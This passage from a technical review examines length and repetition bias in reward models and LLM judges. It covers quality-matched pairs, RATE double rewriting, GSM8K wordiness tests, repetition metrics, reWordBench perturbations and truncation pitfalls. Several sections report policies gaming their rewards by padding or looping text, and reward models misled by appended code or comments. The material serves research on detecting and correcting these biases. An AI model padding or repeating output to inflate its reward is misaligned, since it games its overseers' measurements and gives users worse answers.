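which gives Q = 7.0 and L = 13.3. With equal lengths, people would therefore be expected to choose the better output 57% of the time. On this calculation, length accounts for about two thirds of the original advantage.

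*JudgmentBench* warns against treating all 13.3 points as bias. The longer outputs may have contained more useful analysis, and rewriting outputs to fit a word count may have changed their quality. Some of the points could therefore reflect a reasonable preference for the extra content.

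## Tests that change length and keep quality fixed

The most direct test for length bias gives a reward model two equally good responses of different lengths to the same prompt, called a quality-matched pair. If the longer response reliably scores higher, quality can't be the reason. Most of the effort in these experiments goes into making the pairs, because it is hard to change the length of a text without changing anything else.

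Ordinary responses can't replace such pairs, however many a team collects. Suppose the long responses in a dataset also have fewer typos. The difference between the average scores of long and short responses then includes the effect of the typos, and a larger dataset only measures the mixture more precisely. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define the effect of length instead as

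E[R(x, y_long) − R(x, y_short)],

where R is the reward model's score, x is a prompt, E is the average over prompts and responses, and y_long and y_short are two versions of one response that are the same in everything except length. A dataset contains only one of the two versions, so someone has to write the other.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) divides the features of a response into causal ones, such as factuality and relevance, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting, which are only correlated with it. A quality-matched pair has to keep the causal features fixed. It should also keep the spurious features other than length fixed, because a reward model that scores bullet points highly will seem to reward length if the longer version has more of them.

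### Ways to make a pair

Every method leaves something uncontrolled.

| Method | What else may change |
|---|---|
| Make a verified short answer wordier | The new text may add useful detail or mistakes |
| Compress a long response | The short version may lose something the user needs |
| Write a new response to a set word count | The two responses may differ throughout |
| Adjust existing responses for length with statistics | Longer responses may also differ in content |
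| Score two existing responses against an unrelated prompt | The reward model may treat irrelevant answers differently |

Lengthening and compressing responses can give different results for the same reward model, so Reber and colleagues calculate the two effects separately. Lengthening short responses shows how much reward a terse policy could gain by writing more, while compressing long ones shows how much a wordy policy could lose by being brief. The first effect matters most to a team whose policy starts with 100-token answers.

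The statistical method needs no rewriting. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of social bias, fits the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d,

where p is the probability that a reward model scores one candidate above another, and d is how many more tokens the first candidate has. When d is zero, only β₀ remains, so it gives the preference at equal length. In the part of the study on utilitarian judgements, every model favoured longer candidates, with β₁ between 0.07 and 0.14. Ten extra tokens would therefore raise an even chance to between 67% and 80%.

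Yet accuracy at equal length was within three percentage points of the unadjusted accuracy. The correct candidate was probably longer about as often as it was shorter, so the preference for length helped about as often as it hurt. The formula also can't be extended to large differences in length. With β₁ at 0.07, it predicts that a candidate with 100 extra tokens would win 99.9% of the time, which is hard to believe for full-length responses.

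Srivastava and colleagues take two answers to one question, attach them to a different question and train the reward model to treat them as tied. Neither answer helps with the new question, so they are equal in quality even if one is three times as long. They use these pairs for training, but a tester could also use them. A reward model that scores the longer irrelevant answer higher is responding to length or to some other feature unrelated to the question. It might still behave differently when the answers are relevant.

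### Short and wordy answers to maths problems

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, attempt each problem 100 times, then checked the answers and picked one correct solution and one wrong one. The same model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation, context and detail in each step. Its instructions were to keep the same answer and make the solution at least two to three times as long.

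This produced three texts for each problem:

- a short correct solution, averaging 171 words
- a wrong solution, averaging 184 words
- a wordy correct solution, averaging 477 words.

The test measures how often each of the two correct solutions scores higher than the wrong one. If length has no effect, the two rates should be the same, and a model that guesses should get 50% on both. For comparison, the table's last column gives each model's correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2.

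| Reward model | Short correct beats wrong | Wordy correct beats wrong | Change in points | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.611 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 0.465 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 0.296 |
| Ai2, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 0.369 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.267 |

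The older DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it ranked the wordy correct solutions above the wrong ones 83.7% of the time. Its higher accuracy therefore comes from length, and a wordy wrong solution would probably have scored just as high.

The four newer models changed in the opposite direction. For the Ai2 model, the wordy correct solution lost to the wrong one on 43.8% of problems. The difference between its two rates implies that, on at least 25% of problems, the model ranked the short correct solution above the wrong one and the wordy correct solution below it. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection, a penalty on length strong enough that a short wrong answer can outscore a long correct one. They attribute it to the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for longer responses.

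All four newer models penalized the wordy solutions, even though their scores correlate positively with length on RewardBench 2. A tester who relied on those correlations would have wrongly concluded that the models prefer long responses.

The experiment allows for the possibility that a 477-word solution to a grade-school problem may deserve a lower score, because it never compares the wordy solution with the short correct one. A model's accuracy stays the same if it scores the wordy solution below the short one, as long as both score above the wrong solution. For example, scores of 3 for the short solution, 2 for the wordy one and 0 for the wrong one count as two successes. The measure therefore misses small length effects and detects only those large enough to change whether a correct solution scores above a wrong one.

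Mistakes in the rewrites are a more serious concern. The paper describes checking the original solutions but no such check on the wordy versions. Suppose a share e of the rewrites contained mistakes, and that a reward model chose between those and the wrong solutions at random. The Ai2 model's accuracy would then fall to 56.2% only if

81.2(1 − e) + 50e = 56.2,

which gives e = 80%. The same calculation for the Skywork model built on Llama gives 30%. All five models scored the same rewrites, so mistakes alone can't explain both results, although they may explain part of each. Accuracy on the wordy solutions also rose for all four newer models when the researchers removed a length-related direction from their hidden states, which suggests that the lower scores came at least partly from the wordiness.

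A fourth text, a wordy wrong solution, would have made the results easier to interpret. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) tests judges on questions that combine images and text. In some of its pairs the correct chain of reasoning is long and the wrong one is short, and in others the reverse is true. If a judge is right on 60% of the first kind and 90% of the second, its average accuracy is 75%, with accuracy 15 points lower when the correct chain is long and 15 points higher when it is short. With only the first kind, a low score could mean that the judge is biased against long answers or that it is bad at the subject.

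The same benchmark has harder pairs in which the correct response gives only a final answer and the wrong one gives a full chain of reasoning. These test more than length, because a user may reasonably want to see some working.

The overcorrection may penalize only responses that are far longer than usual, or something else about the wordy rewrites may lower their scores. Fein and colleagues scored 64 ordinary policy responses to each of 807 GSM8K questions. For the four newer models, length and score were almost uncorrelated within a question, with average correlations between −0.024 and 0.030.

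### Rewriting twice

Rewriting a response usually changes more than its length. A language model asked to lengthen an answer may also correct the spelling, tidy the formatting and make the tone more polite, and each of these can change the score. Reber and colleagues designed RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, to remove these side effects. For length, it has four steps:

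1. Label each response in a dataset as long or short.
2. Have a language model rewrite each response to the opposite length and change nothing else.
3. Have it rewrite the result back to the original length category.
4. Compare the scores of the two rewrites and ignore the original.

The paper demonstrates the method on film reviews with a feature that shouldn't affect the score, namely whether a review starts with a vowel. The researchers added typos to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that start with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. The second rewrite started with a vowel again but had no typos, and the score stayed at −5.6.

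Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes the effect of starting with a vowel

−7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0.

Comparing the two rewrites gives

−5.6 − (−5.6) = 0,

which is the right answer, because neither rewrite contains typos.

The method works if the score is a sum of two parts. Let a be the part that depends on the feature being tested and on everything the rewriting leaves alone, and let b be the part that depends on side effects. For a long response, the original and its short rewrite differ by

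a(long) − a(short) + b(original) − b(first rewrite).

The two rewrites differ by

a(long) − a(short) + b(second rewrite) − b(first rewrite).

If rewriting has the same side effects on average in both directions, the last two terms cancel.

### What rewriting twice does to length effects

The paper reports scores from ArmoRM, an open reward model, for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations from Reddit. These scores are enough to compare the two calculations for length. In the table, a positive number means the longer version scored higher.

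| Topic of the answer | Original length | Original compared with rewrite | First rewrite compared with second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person shooters | Short | 0.038 | 0.007 |
| Solid-state drives | Short | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Baseball and cricket | Long | 0.008 | −0.007 |
| Aluminium foil | Short | 0.017 | −0.009 |
| Gravity | Long | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| The website Digg | Long | 0.024 | −0.003 |
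| Industrialisation | Short | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| Nuclear bombs and hurricanes | Long | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Average | | 0.019 | 0.002 |

The longer version scores higher in all eight cases with one rewrite but in only five with two, and the average effect with two is about a ninth as large. The two biggest effects in the third column are for informal answers with little capitalisation or formatting, which GPT-4o tidied up as it lengthened them. Eight answers are too few to estimate the true effect, but they show how misleading a single rewrite can be.

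Side effects are less likely to be the same in both directions for length than for an opening vowel, because lengthening tends to add information and shortening tends to remove it. If the side effects of lengthening raise the score by 0.3 on average and those of shortening raise it by 0.1, the result will be off by 0.2 even after two rewrites.

The second rewrite may also fail to restore the original length. The original answer about solid-state drives lists their smaller size as an advantage without explaining why, but the second rewrite still includes an explanation. The two rewrites may differ less in length than the original and the first rewrite, which would shrink the measured effect even if the reward model favoured length. RATE treats length as a choice between "longer" and "shorter", so it doesn't measure the effect per token.

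Reber and colleagues tested RATE on length in a case where they expected an effect close to zero. They replaced the reward model with a classifier that detects whether a film review is positive, and gradually changed the dataset until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. As the dataset changed, the simple comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing effect of length, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. The estimate from a single rewrite was also close to zero, but drifted downwards as the correlation between length and sentiment increased.

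### How much apparent length bias is an artefact

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to three open reward models that had done well on RewardBench: FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, ArmoRM and OffsetBias. The company NCSOFT developed OffsetBias to reduce several biases of FsfairX, including its preference for length. On the Reddit explanations and film reviews, simply comparing long and short responses gave much larger length effects than RATE did. The researchers conclude that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also conclude that OffsetBias improved on FsfairX by less than it first appears, and that it may have started to penalize complex responses.

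There is good evidence that simple comparisons exaggerate the effect of length. Part of the exaggeration may come from pooling responses to different prompts. The broader claim is weaker, because it rests on a few models and a method that may underestimate length effects. The DeBERTa model in the GSM8K experiment also very strongly preferred wordy answers, even though the question and the correct answer stayed the same.

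Later researchers have adopted RATE more than they have challenged it. The studies below build on or cite it, but none repeats its comparison of the two ways to measure length effects. A repeat wouldn't cost much, since the RATE researchers spent about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o.

### Comparing reward models with people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE's double rewriting to make pairs of responses, then asked people to judge them. To test length, they took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and had GPT-4o write the responses. They tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on a Skywork preference dataset, and three LLM judges. The models preferred the wordier response 60.1% of the time.

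A preference above 50% isn't necessarily a fault, because people might prefer the wordier responses too. The researchers therefore collected three human judgements for each pair and took the majority choice. They report skew, which is how often the model prefers the wordier response, and miscalibration, which is how often the model and the human majority disagree.

The two measures can give very different impressions. Suppose a model and the human majority each prefer the wordier response in 60 of 100 pairs, but their choices are unrelated. They will disagree on about

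2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%

of pairs, even though their skew is identical. A team that compared only the two preference rates would conclude that the model agreed with people. Across all five features in the study, which also included vagueness and flattery, models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The paper describes the disagreement on length as substantial for reward models. For LLM judges, length was one of the two features with the largest disagreement.

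These results seem to conflict with the GSM8K experiment, where newer Skywork models penalized wordiness. The two studies used reward models trained on different versions of Skywork's data, so the developers may have removed the preference between versions. The tasks and comparisons also differed. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared a wordy response with a plainer version of itself, while the GSM8K experiment compared a wordy response with a wrong answer. A model might score the wordier of two good answers to a general question higher and still penalize a very long solution to a simple sum. Running both tests on the same reward models would help explain the conflict.

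With 100 pairs, the standard error of a single model's preference rate is about 5 percentage points, so a rate of 60% is only about two standard errors above an even split. The models all scored the same 100 pairs, so averaging their rates reduces the error less than it would if each model had scored different pairs.

### Testing padding as a specific behaviour

Testers using RATE must choose in advance which feature to test. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with pairs of responses that a reward model has already scored, and trains a language model to suggest why one scored higher. It might suggest that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that start with a direct answer, or to those with extra explanation.

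Two rewrites then test each suggestion. The first adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score. The second removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. If each rewrite had an independent 50% chance of moving the score in the expected direction, both would succeed for 25% of suggestions. On FsfairX, both succeeded for 48.4% of suggestions from the best version of the system and 35.6% of those from GPT-4o. More than half of the suggestions therefore failed at least one test, even though they probably sounded plausible.

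"Verbosity padding" was one of six potential biases that He and colleagues identified in RM-Mistral-7B, another open reward model, from 50 pairs of responses. In their example, the question is how accurate a machine-learning model will be. The short response gives the expected accuracy of around 70%, and the padded one says the same thing in a longer sentence. The result suggests that this reward model tends to favour padding, but the study doesn't give the size of the effect.

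Padding had the opposite effect on FsfairX's scores in another example. A user asked what colour red and blue make, and a concise answer scored −0.660, while a chatty one scored −1.797. Adding conversational padding and unnecessary examples to the concise answer lowered its score by 3.277, but removing them from the chatty answer raised its score by only 0.273. This is a single prompt, but it shows why testers should try both adding and removing padding. Someone who had only shortened the chatty answer would have concluded that padding hardly mattered.

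He and colleagues also checked the quality of the rewrites on 50 pairs scored by a different reward model. Two LLM judges rated from 1 to 10 how well each rewrite made the intended change and preserved the rest of the response. With a plain instruction, GPT-5-mini's ratings averaged 9.38 for additions and 7.97 for removals. After the researchers marked the passages that showed the behaviour and discarded suggestions that didn't fit the pair, the averages rose to 9.60 for additions and 9.32 for removals. Removing a behaviour cleanly seems harder than adding one, so shortening a long response may need more checking than lengthening a short one.

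GPT-5-mini was grading rewrites it had written itself. The second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave similar averages of 9.49 and 9.19 for the improved method. The ratings are good evidence that language models rate the edits as small, but they don't establish that the two versions were equally useful to a reader.

### Can a response get longer without changing in quality?

The three studies that made responses wordier added different things:

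- Fein and colleagues asked for more explanation and additional context, so their wordy solutions probably contain more information than the short ones.
- An example from Bharadwaj and colleagues turns a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise into a longer one that mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day, resistance training and cortisol. It has new facts and more technical vocabulary.
- The padded sentence from He and colleagues only repeats what the response has already said.

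A reader might prefer the second kind of addition, tolerate the first and find the third annoying. None of these experiments measures the effect of length alone, because making a response longer always means adding particular words. Reber and colleagues accept that this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable, and note that changing the instruction to the rewriting model changes the feature being tested. Researchers should therefore state which kind of addition they tested. "The model dislikes length" is too vague for others to check, unlike "adding more explanation to each step lowers accuracy by 25 points".

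Human checks help, but the usual question, which response people prefer, doesn't show whether a pair is matched in quality, because people may have a length bias too. The original results in *JudgmentBench* are consistent with people responding more to which output was longer than to how much longer it was. People might therefore split evenly on a pair in which the shorter response is better.

Correctness avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on taste. A wordy solution that reaches the right answer is still right, so a reward model that ranks it below a wrong one has made a mistake. But correctness is only one part of quality. Two solutions can reach the same answer while one is confusing, skips a step or explains it at the wrong level for a child. If a reward model scores a wordy correct solution slightly lower than a short correct one, checking correctness can't show whether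 the gap comes from a bias against length or a real difference in quality.

### From maths to open-ended writing

Testers can compare responses to a maths problem against a solution known to be wrong, but most writing has no equivalent. A letter of condolence can't be wrong in the way a sum can, and one with twice as many words may be warmer or merely longer. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing. Their GSM8K results don't show whether the same reward models would penalize a detailed travel plan or a thorough legal summary.

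There is reason to expect different results for grade-school math problems and open-ended responses. The answer to a math problem is one number, so most of the extra 300 words are unnecessary, while in an open-ended response they may be what the user wanted. Zhao and colleagues, whose method tries to remove the correlation between length and score, say it remains an open question whether human preferences are independent of length.

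The texts in these experiments are also short compared with what many policies now write. The wordy GSM8K solutions average 477 words, probably under 1,000 tokens, and Bharadwaj and colleagues used responses to one-sentence questions. None of these studies tests whether a reward model would give a different score to a 10,000-token report than to an equally good one of 5,000 tokens. Making such a pair would be much harder, because a language model rewriting a whole report has many more chances to drop a fact or introduce a mistake.

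## Repetition, filler and duplicated content

A tester can lengthen a response by copying part of it, which avoids most of the risks of having a language model rewrite it. Repeating a paragraph in a report adds length but no new information, and there is no rewriting step that could drop a fact or introduce a mistake. Adding filler, meaning text with no information relevant to the prompt, has a similar effect.

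These inputs also make it clearer which response should score higher. A wordy rewrite may be better or worse than the original, depending on what it adds, but a pasted copy only gives the reader more to read. For a prompt x and a response y, the expected result is therefore

r(x, y with padding) ≤ r(x, y).

Readers have good reason to prefer the original to the padded version, so a lower score for the padded version is reasonable. But the drop can be too large, for example if one repeated sentence makes a correct answer score below a wrong one.

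Some repetition is useful, such as a song's chorus, a closing summary in a long report, or a repeated warning to turn off the power in instructions for rewiring a socket. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of undesirable habits in models' answers, counts repetition as a failure only if it makes a response less efficient or harder to read, and excludes necessary restatement and limited emphasis. A tester should therefore leave out prompts that ask for repetition and be careful with summaries of long texts.

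### Kinds of padding and a way to measure repetition

Suppose a user asks how to make hard-boiled eggs, and the answer is "Boil the eggs for ten minutes. Cool them in cold water." The table shows six ways to pad this answer and a simple measure of repetition for each.

| Kind of padding | Text added at the end | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer duplication | Both sentences again | 0.48 |
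| Repeated sentence | "Boil the eggs for ten minutes." | 0.31 |
| Loop | "Cold water. Cold water. Cold water." | 0.31 |
| Paraphrased repetition | "After 600 seconds in the pan, chill each one under the tap." | 0 |
| Stock phrase | "I hope this helps!" | 0 |
| Irrelevant but fluent text | "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal." | 0 |

The measure counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

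repetition = 1 − (number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams).

The table uses pairs of adjacent words and ignores punctuation. With the first sentence repeated, the answer has 17 words and therefore 16 pairs. Five pairs occur twice, which leaves 11 different pairs, so the result is 1 − 11/16 = 0.31.

The measure misses half the kinds of padding in the table. The paraphrase repeats both instructions but shares no pair of words with the original, so it scores 0, the same as an answer with no padding. Catching it requires a person or a model that can compare meanings.

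Exact copies are much easier to detect than reworded ones. One measure is the share of word pairs that appeared earlier in the text. If a long text has no repetition of its own, two copies score about 0.5, three about 0.67 and ten about 0.9. Ordinary text also scores above zero because pairs such as "of the" recur, and the score tends to rise with length, so a 10,000-word report should be compared with others of that length. A short loop may barely change the score of such a report, so it helps to score each section separately.

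Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) use this measure in *Linking Process to Outcome* to track maths policies during training. They calculate it for word pairs and three-word runs, and take the higher value. Before counting, they remove code and formulas, where some repetition is normal. A response that repeats one formula hundreds of times might therefore score low on this measure.

### Whether LLM judges penalize repetition

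*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether LLM judges prefer repetitive answers, using 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the researchers inserted the new version before the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%).

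These judges are long out of date, and the sample was small. GPT-4 also wrote the padding it later judged, which may have affected its result. The design is still useful because it compares each answer with a padded version of itself, and because the n-gram measure would miss much of the rephrased text.

Wang and colleagues tested whether newer judges can identify repetition when told to look for it. Human annotators labelled 2,500 responses for repetition and three other failures: leaked reasoning, contradictions and analysis that only looks like reasoning. The table shows the results for Hy3, a judge that received only the text of each response. Precision is the share of the judge's labels that people agreed with, and recall is the share of people's labels that the judge found.

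| Failure | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked reasoning | 98.7% | 83.0% |
| Repetition | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Contradiction | 48.8% | 69.8% |
| Empty reasoning | 49.5% | 57.1% |

Hy3 missed about one in five of the repetitive responses. The sample was probably harder than usual, because Wang and colleagues drew about 30% of it from responses on which three earlier judges had disagreed. But they also chose responses so that around 70% would contain at least one failure. If a team's own responses are rarely repetitive, false alarms could make up a larger share of the responses Hy3 labels repetitive.

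A judge may detect repetition without lowering the grade for it. It might label a paragraph as repetitive when asked about it directly, yet still rate the whole answer as thorough. A test of the judge's ordinary grading therefore has to include the instructions the team will use in practice.

### Adding text to both responses

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested seven trained reward models and three LLM judges that had ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. They altered the benchmark's prompts and responses in 28 ways and checked whether each model still scored the chosen response above the rejected one. Three of the alterations add or duplicate text:

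- **Empty phrases:** the prompt and both responses end with five phrases, each either "and true is true" or "and false is not true".
- **Other program appended:** the rejected Python program follows the chosen one in the first response, and the order is reversed in the second.
- **Copied response:** the prompt begins with a copy of the chosen response and an instruction to ignore it, while both responses stay the same.

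The table gives accuracy before and after each alteration. The starting values differ because the alterations apply to different parts of RewardBench.

| Model | Empty phrases | Other program appended | Copied response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 3B | 91% → 87% | 96% → 47% | 92% → 64% |
| GRM, 8B | 90% → 87% | 96% → 50% | 92% → 58% |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 92% → 85% | 93% → 15% | 91% → 82% |
| URM, 8B | 88% → 82% | 86% → 13% | 87% → 44% |
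| QRM, 8B | 71% → 83% | 70% → 21% | 71% → 68% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 89% → 87% | 96% → 39% | 92% → 83% |
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | 85% → 79% | 80% → 49% | 79% → 64% |
| Skywork-Critic (judge), 8B | 90% → 89% | 97% → 62% | 92% → 79% |
| Skywork-Critic (judge), 70B | 93% → 92% | 99% → 49% | 95% → 81% |
| Self-taught evaluator (judge), 70B | 89% → 89% | 98% → 81% | 92% → 87% |

The empty phrases changed the three judges' accuracy by only about a point. Some of the trained models lost 5 to 7 points, more than the usual numerical noise on RewardBench. QRM's accuracy rose by 12 points. Meaningless phrases can't make a good response easier to recognise, so this rise also suggests that the scores depend on something other than quality.

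The appended programs had a much larger effect. Every original program ends in a return statement, so Python never runs the appended code, and the first response still works while the second still fails. Both responses now contain the same two programs and are about the same length, so length can't explain the drop.

The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had 15% accuracy, meaning it scored the failing response higher 85% of the time. A model that couldn't distinguish the two responses would be right about half the time. The most likely explanation is that the model gave more weight to the last program, even though that program never runs. Adding text after an answer can therefore change which part of the response determines the score.

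When the prompt already contained the chosen response, URM scored the rejected one higher in 56% of cases. This result is harder to interpret. URM may have lowered the score of text that repeated the conversation, which would often be reasonable, or it may have applied the instruction to ignore the copied text to the response as well.

The content of repeated filler also matters. In another test, Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs, and the same Skywork model's accuracy stayed at 93%. When they changed the comments on the wrong program to "# good", the model's accuracy fell to 22%. The amount of added text was almost the same in both cases, so the words must have caused the difference. A tester who uses only one kind of filler could easily miss this effect.

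These accuracies show whether padding changes the order of two responses, but not whether it raises their scores. If a repeated paragraph added 3 points to every response, accuracy would stay the same, yet a policy could gain 3 points by repeating a paragraph. Wu and colleagues also found that their alterations changed scores by large amounts. However, the empty phrases appear in the prompt too, so a change in score could come from the odd prompt instead of the padded response.

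The direct way to test the effect of duplication is to score an answer, then score it again with a second copy pasted after it. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues did exactly this. The padded answer about mixing colours in *RewardExplainer* comes close, but it covers only one prompt. A team that wants to know how its reward model treats duplicated answers will probably have to run the test itself, which requires no new data and very little computing time.

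Wu and colleagues also tried to make a reward model less sensitive to such changes. They had a language model paraphrase each training response y as ỹ, and added the term

α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

to the loss, with α set to 10. This penalizes the model for giving different scores to a response and its paraphrase. The average loss of accuracy from the alterations fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points on chat questions and from 20.7 to 15.8 on reasoning. Accuracy on the unaltered chat questions also fell, from 93.6% to 90.5%. The averages cover many kinds of alteration, so they don't show how much the method helps with added text.

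### Repetition in trained policies

Policies can also learn to repeat themselves during training when repetition earns a higher reward. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on scores from process reward models, which score every step of a solution. With two existing types of process reward model, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. The responses became very long, and their repetition scores approached the maximum of 1.

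One response begins with a sensible attempt to find the sum of nine terms of a sequence, but makes a mistake in the last line and starts again. It then repeats "Let's solve the first 9 terms:" several times and ends with only the fragments "Let" and "Let9".

How the software combines step scores helps explain why repeating a step can raise the overall score. Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the policy then repeats the last step 20 times, scoring 0.9 each time.

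| Way of combining the scores | Three steps | With 20 repeated steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.6 | 20.6 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.65 | 0.08 |

For reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues summed the scores of later steps, which rewards repetition as long as each repeated step gets a positive score. For best-of-N selection with the same two scorers, they used the minimum step score, which repeating a good step can't raise. A scorer could therefore pass a best-of-N test and still reward repetition in training.

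The paper's own method, conditional reward modelling, gives each step a reward of log(1 − h), where h is the estimated probability that the solution first goes wrong at that step. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so an extra step can't increase the total reward. Training with this reward was stable, and the final model solved 43.3% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 10.0% and 13.3% for the models trained on the other two scorers.

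The sign of the reward can't fully explain response length. When Zhang and colleagues took the logarithm of the older scorers' outputs, the responses became very short and the accuracy gains didn't appear. They also tried their own scorer without the logarithm, which made its rewards positive. That should have encouraged extra steps, but those responses became very short too. A penalty on each step may stop loops but make responses too short, so a team needs to monitor both problems.

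Rewards based directly on length can also encourage repetition. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, tested the formula

reward = length / maximum length + correctness,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. By step 54 of training, 52.9% of responses had run into the length limit, and accuracy had dropped sharply. With their maximum of 3,072 tokens, a response that reaches the limit without an answer earns 1, almost as much as the 1.10 for a correct answer of 300 tokens.

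Their own formula rewards a moderate length and doesn't use the correct answers at all. If x is the length divided by the maximum, the length reward with their default settings is

- 1 − (1 − 2x)², if x is at most 0.5
- 1 − 2(2x − 1)², if x is above 0.5.

The reward peaks at half the maximum length, or 1,536 tokens, and falls to −1 at the limit. This formula kept most responses within the limit, but it doesn't distinguish reasoning from filler. A 768-token solution earns 0.75. Pasting in a second copy raises the reward to 1, provided the response still passes a separate format check. A third copy lowers it to 0.5.

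Xin and colleagues found repeated phrases in some responses to hard problems, and suggest that the policy may have been exploiting the length reward. Even so, their main 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.8% on three maths tests, compared with 53.0% after training on correct answers. Average accuracy can improve while some responses become repetitive, so teams should track repetition separately.

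A separate penalty can also help. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to detect their four failures and subtracted a penalty for each during reinforcement learning. Compared with training on correctness alone, the share of direct answers with at least one failure was 13 points lower for one model and 14 for another, while accuracy changed by less than one point. These figures cover all four failures together, so the reduction in repetition alone may have been larger or smaller.

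### Filler and the scoring limit

Adding one or two sentences may not reveal a problem. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that the score of some repetitive nonsense rose sharply only when the reward model received it at full length. Testers should therefore try long padding too, but it may exceed the scoring limit and change which text the model receives.

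Suppose the input limit is 2,048 tokens, the prompt has 300 tokens, and the answer has 1,200, with its conclusion in the last 200. If the software cuts the end of overlong inputs, the effect of filler depends on where the tester puts it.

| Filler | Answer tokens received | Filler tokens received |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 0 |
| 500 tokens before the answer | 1,200 | 500 |
| 800 tokens before the answer | 948 | 800 |
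| 2,000 tokens before the answer | 0 | 1,748 |
| 800 tokens after the answer | 1,200 | 548 |
| 2,000 tokens after the answer | 1,200 | 548 |

With 800 tokens of filler at the start, the reward model doesn't receive the conclusion. A lower score may then be due to the missing text rather than the filler. The tester can separate the two effects by also scoring the first 948 tokens of the answer without filler. If the full answer scores 3.0, the shortened one 2.2 and the padded one 1.9, the missing text accounts for 0.8 of the drop and the filler for 0.3. The shortened and padded versions should either both end with an end-of-sequence token or both lack one, because this token can also change the score.

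Filler at the end causes a different mistake. In the last two rows, the model receives the same text if both fillers begin with the same 548 tokens, so the scores are equal. A tester who plotted score against the amount of filler would see a flat line and might conclude that the model ignores extra filler. Duplicating a 2,000-token answer is even more misleading, because the model receives only the first 1,748 tokens of the original, with or without the copy. The padded version doesn't score higher, so the reward model seems not to reward duplication, even though it never received the copy.

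Software that cuts the start of the input reverses these effects. Filler after the answer then causes the software to cut the prompt and eventually the beginning of the answer, while filler before the answer may never reach the model.

When a judge receives two responses in one prompt, padding in the first can also push part of the second past the input limit. With the same limit and two 700-token answers, everything fits, not counting the judge's instructions. If the tester duplicates the first answer, the input grows to 2,400 tokens and the software cuts the last 352, about half of the second answer. The padded answer may win only because the other one is incomplete. Swapping the order helps reveal this, because the unpadded answer comes first and the cut removes only part of the duplicate.

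## Corrections for length bias and their side effects

A team that finds length bias in its reward model can adjust the scores, retrain the model or edit the hidden states used to compute the scores. Each correction relies on an assumption about which part of the score comes from length. If that assumption is wrong, the correction may remove credit for useful detail or leave the bias in place.

### Subtracting a fixed amount per token

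A length penalty subtracts the same amount for every token:

corrected score = r − λ × length,

where r is the original score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the penalties for unfinished responses, it applies to every response. It assumes that scores rise with length in a straight line, so that the tenth hundred tokens inflate a score as much as the first hundred.

Suppose a correct answer of 400 tokens scores 3.0 and a wrong answer of 150 tokens scores 2.0. The table shows their corrected scores, with λ measured in points per 100 tokens.

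| λ | Correct answer, 400 tokens | Wrong answer, 150 tokens | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Correct |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Correct |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Tie |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | Wrong |

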